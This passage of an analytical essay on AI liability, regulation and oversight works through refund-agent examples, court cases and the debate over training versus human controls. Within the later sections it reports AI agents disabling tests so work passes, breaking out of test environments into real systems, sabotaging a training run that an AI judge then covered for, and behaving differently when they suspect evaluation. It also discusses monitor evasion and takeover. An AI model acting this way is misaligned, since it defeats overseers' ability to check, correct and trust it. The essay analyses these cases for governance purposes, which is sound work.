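The new ban gives operators and providers different duties. An operator breaks it only by using a system to make such images. A provider also breaks it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the images from its system and it hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The precautions the regulation lists include training the model to refuse, cleaning the training data, filtering outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. EU legislators thus treat training and human-side constraints as parts of one duty, and place most of it on the provider, which can take all of these measures.

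EU law does less to help injured people get compensation. AIhub notes that the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make it easier for them to sue. A person whom the instalment agent wrongly rejects will mostly have to rely on national law.

### Existing law in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its regulators instead apply the laws that already govern a business, whether an employee or an AI agent does the work. On 30 October 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator, published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement explains how existing rules apply to personal AI agents, what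 each regulator is already doing, and how they will work together as more people use such agents.

The regulators followed it on 16 November with a letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026) setting out what they expect of firms selling these products. Eight days later Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK, and the CMA (2026) responded that the same consumer law applies to it as to any other product. Meta must give customers clear information that doesn't mislead them or leave out anything important, and its terms must be fair. With a product like Muse, one company is both the provider and the operator, so these duties fall on a business that can also change the model.

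ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks* summarises an earlier DRCF paper, from March, as saying that a business that deploys an agent remains legally responsible however autonomous the agent is. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the CMA's guidance is that traders should have people regularly review how their agents perform, including how they handle refunds and complaints, and should quickly correct an agent that breaks the rules.

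The shop whose AI agent handles refunds therefore already has legal duties to customers of its British website. UK law gives a customer 30 days to return a faulty coat for a full refund. If the agent refuses that refund, the shop has broken the law, just as if an employee had refused it. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has also been able to fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first.

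An advantage of the British approach is that the law protects customers without anyone first having to decide whether a system is high-risk. But it gives operators less guidance on how to comply. The shop knows that it must pay the refund, but has to work out for itself whether a cap, a reviewer or a better instruction will make the agent do so.

### What providers' terms leave to the operator

Contracts assign duties even where no special law does. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and that it uses to train them. It says that operators must accept the company's usage policies, and that by doing so they "take on responsibility for ensuring Claude is used appropriately within their platforms". Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator's instructions roughly as an employee would treat those of a fairly trusted manager,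 and to follow them without stated reasons if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them.

That trust has limits. An operator may narrow what Claude does, for instance to refunds, but may not direct it to work against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should still tell a customer what it can't help with, so that she can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. These limits depend on Claude's training, while the operator's responsibility comes from a contract. If the shop told Claude to mislead customers about their rights, Claude might refuse, and Anthropic could also close the shop's account.

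Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 adds duties for operators in fields such as law, healthcare and finance. When a product advises members of the public or makes decisions about them in these fields, a qualified professional must first review the output, and the operator must disclose that AI was involved. Human approval is therefore a condition of access to the model. However, the policy relies on the operator's promise to comply, and Anthropic would have difficulty telling from its own servers whether a professional had reviewed anything.

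Providers' contracts usually limit what an operator can recover from the provider. Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 generally capped what either side could owe the other at the fees for the previous 12 months. A shop that paid £12,000 a year for the model and lost £1 million through a fault in it would get back at most £12,000. Such a limit binds only the parties to the contract, so an injured stranger could still try to sue the provider.

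### What a precaution is worth

Economists judge such arrangements by whether they lead someone to take the precautions that are worth taking. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. If a precaution costs $c$ and reduces the yearly probability of a loss $L$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it is worth taking when

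$$c < (p_0 - p_1)L.$$

Suppose the shop could spend £20,000 a year on checks that reduce the chance of a £1 million loss from 5% to 2%. The expected loss would fall by £30,000, from £50,000 to £20,000, so the checks would be worth their cost.

If the provider could achieve the same reduction for £5,000, the duty belongs with the provider. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply the least-cost avoider. Once the provider has acted, the shop's checks may no longer be worthwhile. If they would only reduce the remaining risk from 2% to 1%, they would cost £20,000 to save £10,000. A law requiring every precaution from everyone would therefore waste money.

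In theory, bargaining could shift the duty to the party that can meet it at lower cost, even if the law first places it on the other. Suppose the provider could fix a problem for £5,000, while the shop's own checks would cost £20,000. A liable shop could pay the provider £10,000 for the fix, and both would be better off than if the shop ran the checks. In practice, a small shop accepts the provider's standard terms or goes without the model, and it may not know that the £5,000 fix exists.

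Liability also gives less reason to take precautions when the liable party can't pay for all the damage. A shop with only £200,000 to lose will go bankrupt whether the damage is £200,000 or £1 million. The checks cost £20,000 but reduce the shop's own expected loss by only £6,000, from £10,000 to £4,000, so it won't pay for them. It would need about £667,000 at stake before the checks paid for themselves.

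| Who could take the precaution | Cost | Saving to that party | Worth it to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop that bears the whole loss | £20,000 | £30,000 | Yes |
| Provider that bears the whole loss | £5,000 | £30,000 | Yes |
| Shop with £200,000 to lose | £20,000 | £6,000 | No |
| Shop that pays only half the time, because many victims never claim | £20,000 | £15,000 | No |
| Provider that owes at most £12,000 in fees | £5,000 | £360 | No |

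A provider can often fix a fault once for all its customers, so the last row is less discouraging than it looks. With 14 similar customers, the savings would exceed £5,000 even under the limit. But a fault that affects only one shop's unusual use of the model may never be worth the provider's attention.

Compulsory insurance can restore the shop's incentive. An insurer that covered the full £1 million would charge at least £50,000 a year without the checks and could charge as little as £20,000 with them, so the shop would again save £30,000. But the insurer has to be able to verify the checks, and confirming that a payment cap exists is much easier than confirming that a reviewer is paying attention.

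All these calculations depend on probabilities that, for AI agents, are mostly guesses, and a small error can reverse the answer. If the checks lowered the risk by one percentage point instead of three, they would save £10,000 and the shop would be right to skip them. Duties such as keeping logs don't depend on these estimates, and are useful partly because the logs improve later ones.

### An airline's chatbot and a car on Autopilot

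Courts have begun to decide who pays when an automated system fails. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

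Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told him. In February 2024 the tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

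The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. *Who Owns the Agent?* concludes that a company is responsible for whatever acts on its website. That is a sensible rule for operators, but the decision is narrower. It concerned wrong information that a customer had relied on, and it doesn't bind other courts.

The small sum also shows how liability can fail to deter. If a chatbot misled 1,000 customers and each lost 650 dollars, their losses would total 650,000 dollars. If only one in a hundred went to a tribunal, the company would pay them 6,500 dollars. A regulator that can act for all the customers at once gives the company a stronger reason to check the chatbot.

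*Benavides v. Tesla* was a much larger case, and it divided fault between a company and the person using its product. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

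Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, in part because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated its abilities. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

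McGee, who had settled separately, was supposed to supervise the car, and the jury held him mostly responsible for failing to. But it didn't excuse Tesla, so he didn't become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The least-cost argument supports some liability for Tesla, because a software limit on where Autopilot can operate would apply to every car and wouldn't depend on drivers paying attention.

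Splitting fault can preserve both parties' incentive to take precautions. In the earlier example, a provider that expected to pay 33% of a £1 million loss would still take the precaution, because spending £5,000 would save it £9,900. But if its share were below about 17%, the precaution would cost the provider more than it saved.

### A US bill to protect providers

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Senate in June 2025, would move liability towards people who use AI professionally. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over their products' errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. The professional would remain liable under the usual rules of the profession.

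In return, a developer would have to publish documentation of what the model can and can't do, along with the specification that guides its behaviour, and keep both up to date. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The argument for the bill is reasonable. A doctor knows the patient and can check a suggested dose, which the developer can't do. Professionals also tend to carry insurance, so an injured patient is more likely to be compensated than someone harmed by a small firm with no assets.

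The bill's weakness is that documenting a model's faults doesn't prevent them from causing harm. A hospital that reads about a model's tendency to confuse two drugs can warn its doctors, but only the developer can correct the model. If the correction costs the developer £5,000 and the hospital's extra checks cost £20,000, the bill removes the developer's liability for failing to take the cheaper precaution. The developer might still correct the model to keep its customers. Outside professional services, the developer would remain liable, so the bill wouldn't change the refund shop's position.

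### Liability acts through the operator's choices

Even a perfectly designed liability rule doesn't deter the model itself. DeBardeleben (2026) develops this point in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. An employee who considers hiding a mistake knows that she could lose her job or professional standing, and this affects her decision. A model has no career to protect. Engineers can make repairs after a failure by retraining the model or switching it off, but the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

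His example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the program to finish by relaxing the accuracy requirement or by switching off the test that shows something is wrong. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her reputation. The agent may make the change even if it can predict that doing so will hide an error, because it was told to get the program to finish. Holding the laboratory liable can prevent the change only indirectly, by giving the laboratory a reason to install a safeguard, such as a rule that the agent can't switch off tests.

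One reply is that nobody holds an aircraft's autopilot accountable either, and that regulating the airline and the manufacturer works well. DeBardeleben partly agrees, and his argument depends on this, but he adds that the organisation has to turn its liability into controls before the agent acts. Otherwise liability determines who pays without changing what happens. In the formula for predictability, liability does not itself change the model's tendencies, so it improves behaviour only if it leads the operator to change the conditions $C$. Liability works the same way for a provider, except that the provider can also train the model differently.

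DeBardeleben applies this to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, none of which a person had individually directed. But OpenAI had told the system to attempt advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on a test environment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying the model had "gone rogue", because it was still pursuing its assigned task.

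DeBardeleben thinks engineers could in principle give models something to lose, but that this would be risky because a system with a stake in its own future might resist being shut down or conceal its faults. The labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues gives this worry some support, because the prospect of changes to later models made Claude Mythos Preview's work less honest.

He would instead separate proposing an action from approving it. In the simulation example, one component drafts the change and another examines the change and the evidence. Sensitive changes need further approval, and a later audit checks for a gradual loss of safeguards that no single decision would reveal. He grants that much of this is ordinary reliability engineering, and that it lowers the risk but doesn't guarantee a safe action.

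A second model is a weak check on the first if it shares the first one's tendencies. DeBardeleben cites a simulated case from Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. A shop that uses a model to issue refunds should therefore not rely on a copy of that model to approve them if it wants to avoid liability for wrong refunds.

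## The objection that the burden moves and nothing is guaranteed

Caps, reviewers and liability rules all give people responsibilities that a perfectly trained model would make unnecessary. One objection is that this is unfair, because these people often lack the knowledge, power or time to prevent harm. Another is that the harm can happen anyway. The two objections need separate answers, because a constraint's fairness doesn't determine whether it works.

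### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

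A presidential commission found that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident. It also criticised their training, unclear procedures and the control room's design. A similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed clear instructions on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

A refund reviewer could end up in the same position. Suppose her screen shows "policy check passed" whenever the agent's output contains those words, even if no software has compared the refund with the policy. If she then approves a wrong payment, the log lists her as the approver.

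### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people do badly. He thinks the policies can therefore do more damage than wasting a reviewer's time, by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say.

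A rule requiring human review could leave the public worse off if it leads an office to adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year, and its staff get 3% of them wrong, or 300. A new algorithm would get 5% wrong, or 500, so the office would not use it alone, but it buys the algorithm because an official must review every decision. If the officials catch 13.6% of the errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, 432 wrong decisions remain. That is fewer than the algorithm would make without review, but 132 more than the staff made before.

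Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then examine and reject the plan. This seems right for decisions about benefits or prison sentences, provided the agency also measures how well its staff do without the algorithm. Otherwise the rule could block a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. Planted errors would supply some of the evidence about oversight.

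### A test for fair responsibility

Making someone responsible for preventing harm is useful only if it can change what that person does. An employee who doesn't know about a risk has no reason to act. Knowing doesn't help if she can't refuse the payment or stop the system, and being able to refuse helps little if she would lose her job for doing so.

The question about knowledge has to cover what a person could have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise a shop could escape responsibility by never testing its agent.

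Suppose a manager at the refund shop tells one employee to approve all 1,000 requests in two hours. That gives her 7.2 seconds per request, while people in Hossain's experiment took a median of 16.3 seconds on even the simplest display. After a run of wrong payments, the test might come out as follows.

| Who | Knew, or could have known? | Could act? | Could afford to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Yes, in general terms | Yes, by refusing a payment | No, at 7.2 seconds each |
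| Her manager | Yes, from a simple calculation | Yes, by reducing the workload | Yes |
| The shop, for a hidden fault in the model | Only if the provider disclosed it | Not by correcting the model | Does not arise |
| The shop, for having no payment cap | Yes | Yes | Yes, a cap is cheap |
| A customer whose valid claim the agent refused | No | Only by complaining afterwards | Often not |

The complaint about unfair burdens is therefore correct about the reviewer and about a shop that must answer for a fault only the provider could find, but wrong about the manager and the missing cap. The test can also put the burden on the person nearest the machine. George McGee, the driver in the Autopilot case, knew he was supposed to watch the road and could have left his phone on the floor.

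The last row matters because a loss still falls on someone when nobody has a duty to prevent it. If the shop has no duty to check refunds, a customer who is wrongly refused one loses the money, and she is usually the person least able to prevent the mistake. So a critic has to show both that a constraint burdens operators and that somebody better placed could carry that burden.

### Different meanings of "guarantee"

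The complaint that constraints don't secure a result runs together several things that an operator might promise.

A guarantee about actions rules out specific actions by the system, such as paying out more than £10,000 in a day. Like any enforced limit, it holds only if the checker works and every payment passes through it. Under those conditions the objection fails, because the system can't exceed the cap. But the cap doesn't ensure that refunds are correct, so the objection does apply to an operator who presents the cap as a guarantee against harm.

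A lower probability of harm is a weaker promise than a guarantee. With triage, the refund shop's careful reviewers catch 5.6 of the agent's 10 daily errors. That is no guarantee, but 4.4 remaining errors are better than 10. The objection is stronger when nobody has measured the reduction, because a shop that never tests its reviewers can't tell whether 4.4 errors remain or nine.

Compensation is paid after the harm, so it can prevent harm only by giving operators a reason to take precautions. The objection is therefore right that compensation can't guarantee safety. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, paying it later with interest may fully repair the wrong, but if the agent sends a customer's address to a stalker, no payment can make the address secret again. Even the payment is uncertain if the operator has too few assets to cover it.

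The objection is right that human-side constraints cannot guarantee outcomes. A guarantee would need a rule that identified every harmful result in advance, and a refund agent exists because nobody can write such a rule for the stories customers tell. The objection would favour training only if training could do better.

### Training offers no guarantee either

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed arguments about whether its training has worked, but even these fall well short of a guarantee. The case in its *Risk Report* (2026) rests on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. If such misalignment has gone unnoticed, the company considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

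Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed this part of the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

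The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Their conclusion is also a problem for supporters of external controls, because examples missing from the public version suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. An assurance that rests on a model's limited abilities weakens as models become more capable.

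Researchers could be more confident in training if a model behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The tests estimate $P(B \in A \mid C)$ under conditions $C$ that include the model's suspicion, but an operator needs the probability under conditions where the model may suspect nothing.

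A model's suspicion could make a test much less informative. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test, its true rate of misbehaviour under those conditions is probably below 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But if the model is suspicious in 960 of those runs and suspicion affects its behaviour, only the other 40 show what it does without suspicion. Good behaviour in all 40 is compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 7%. Even this estimate is reliable only if the 40 runs are typical, and they may be the ones that offered the least temptation.

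A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during the company's own behavioural audits, an automated judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company says little about how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much.

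It could make behaviour look worse as well as better. During the institute's July tests, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%.

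In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning describes the world as a simulation.

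### Why an operator still needs a well-trained model

If neither training nor human-side constraints can guarantee predictable behaviour, the lack of a guarantee isn't a reason to choose training over constraints. It also doesn't show that constraints can replace training.

If a model attempts a harmful action with probability $m$, and the controls around it miss such an attempt with probability $c$, the harm occurs with probability

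$$m \times c.$$

OpenAI's tests of its security models give realistic values for $m$. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked a forbidden target in 5.51% of runs, and its successor in 0.07%. Suppose an operator's monitor misses one attack in ten. In 10,000 runs, it would miss about 55 attacks by the older model and fewer than one by the newer model. To match that with the older model, the operator would need a monitor that missed only about one attack in 800. Few operators could build one, and buying the newer model is much easier.

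The calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well on both models. A model that is better at avoiding attacks may also be better at hiding the ones it makes, which would raise $c$.

Training can't replace the operator's work either. No amount of training would give the shop a firm limit of £10,000 a day, and a reviewer can look up an order that the model never saw. The two approaches also fail for partly different reasons, so each catches some errors that the other misses.

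Sometimes the human safeguards and the model's own behaviour fail at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. All four break-ins would have been prevented if the tests had been configured correctly, or if the model had stopped when it reached a real company's computers.

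Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, including one from January that the company didn't discover until August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further case as serious. The audit was impressive, but the systems' owners would surely have preferred to be alerted in January.

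### Much more capable systems

Everything so far concerns models whose actions people can at least examine. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think external control can keep working as AI improves, because a system's capability is different from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but think people can still decide what a capable system may act on.

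They expect organisations to give AI systems power in stages. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. The defences that protect banks and power grids from criminals would also protect them from a misaligned AI.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees that control matters in the early stages, and that it might work indefinitely if AI stayed at roughly its present level. In the group's own scenario, a mediocre control system gives humanity some of the time it needs. But the group doubts that control alone would restrain a system far more capable than its supervisors. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees are working for the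 enemy.

The two sides therefore agree on a good deal about strategy and disagree mainly about facts.

| Question | Control can suffice | Alignment is also needed |
|---|---|---|
| How far will AI outperform people who have AI tools? | Not by much in most work that matters | Far enough to defeat their checks |
| How fast will it improve? | Gradually, as AI takes over more research | Very fast, once AI begins to improve itself within 2 to 10 years |
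| Who sets the pace of adoption? | Cautious institutions and their regulators | The most aggressive users |
| Will dangerous behaviour show up early? | Usually, in less important work | A capable system could conceal it |

METR estimated in November that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times as fast, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. At 1.9 times, a year's work takes a little over six months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, though it considers the catastrophic risk from those models low.

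This is faster than "gradually" suggests, but a single estimate can't show that the factor will keep rising as each generation of models helps build the next, which a self-improvement loop requires. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

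Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about deception has fared worse. They called deception an engineering problem and expected advances in AI to improve detection too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detecting a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do. Better tools could reverse the trend, but for now it counts against Narayanan and Kapoor.

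The evidence on withholding power is mixed. After the July incident, the British institute did roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. It paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests, restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the tests' design. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says most testing could resume about two months after the institute reported the incident.

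The case for granting AI agents power in stages assumes that the early stages are harmless. But in 2026 some tests reached real people, in one case because evaluators had deliberately given the agents internet access and in others by mistake. OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests by themselves. Good behaviour at one stage may also reveal little about the next, as Summer Yue found when she moved her email agent to her real inbox.

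Both sides are partly right about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor found that hospitals and courts still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to predict what will happen to individuals. AI Futures Project responds with a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospital. A hospital can withhold access to its records but has little control over what doctors type into their phones.

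None of this proves that control must fail against a far more capable system, because nobody has built one to test, but the evidence from 2026 makes it unwise to rely on control alone. The dispute hardly matters for the refund agent, since the shop can give it only a few tools and set a cap. A company that uses AI to design its next AI has no equally simple option.

### What competition does to precautions

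Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that the market will favour well-controlled AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of four companies, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think the companies' attitudes to safety partly caused these results.

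They also acknowledge many counterexamples, including garment factories, steamboats and mines. Their owners could leave workers and passengers to bear the cost of an accident, so a careful owner paid for precautions that a careless rival avoided. These races ended when regulators made companies bear the costs.

In the refund shop, the same precaution can fall on either side of this line. The shop spends £30 a day on 200 reviews at 15p each, and the reviewers catch 5.6 errors averaging £30 each. If the errors are payments to people who weren't entitled to them, the reviewers save the shop £168 a day, which leaves it £138 a day better off than a competitor without reviewers. The competitor then has good reason to copy it.

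If the errors are instead refusals of valid claims, correcting them costs the shop money it would otherwise have kept. The careful shop pays £30 a day for the reviews and £168 in extra refunds, so it is £198 a day worse off than its rival, or about £72,000 a year. Some customers would notice and shop elsewhere, but most people rarely return a coat and can't compare how shops handle refunds before buying one.

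Competition is thus most likely to weaken the precautions that protect other people. It can also make them unaffordable, because a shop with thin margins may be unable to spend £72,000 that its rivals don't. A large enough fine can remove the financial advantage of neglect. If a regulator catches one offender in ten each year, the fine has to exceed about £720,000 before neglect costs more on average than taking the precautions.

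AI companies are under similar pressure. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how fast development and the rising cost of computing put pressure on the researchers who test new models. But companies sometimes accept a delay. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the year's incidents.

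Such restraint is hard to sustain if rivals can't confirm that everyone is practising it. Cotra doubts that outside evaluators can yet verify most of what companies claim about safety, because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A payment cap is much easier to verify, because an inspector can request a £60 refund from a shop with a £50 limit and see whether the money arrives.
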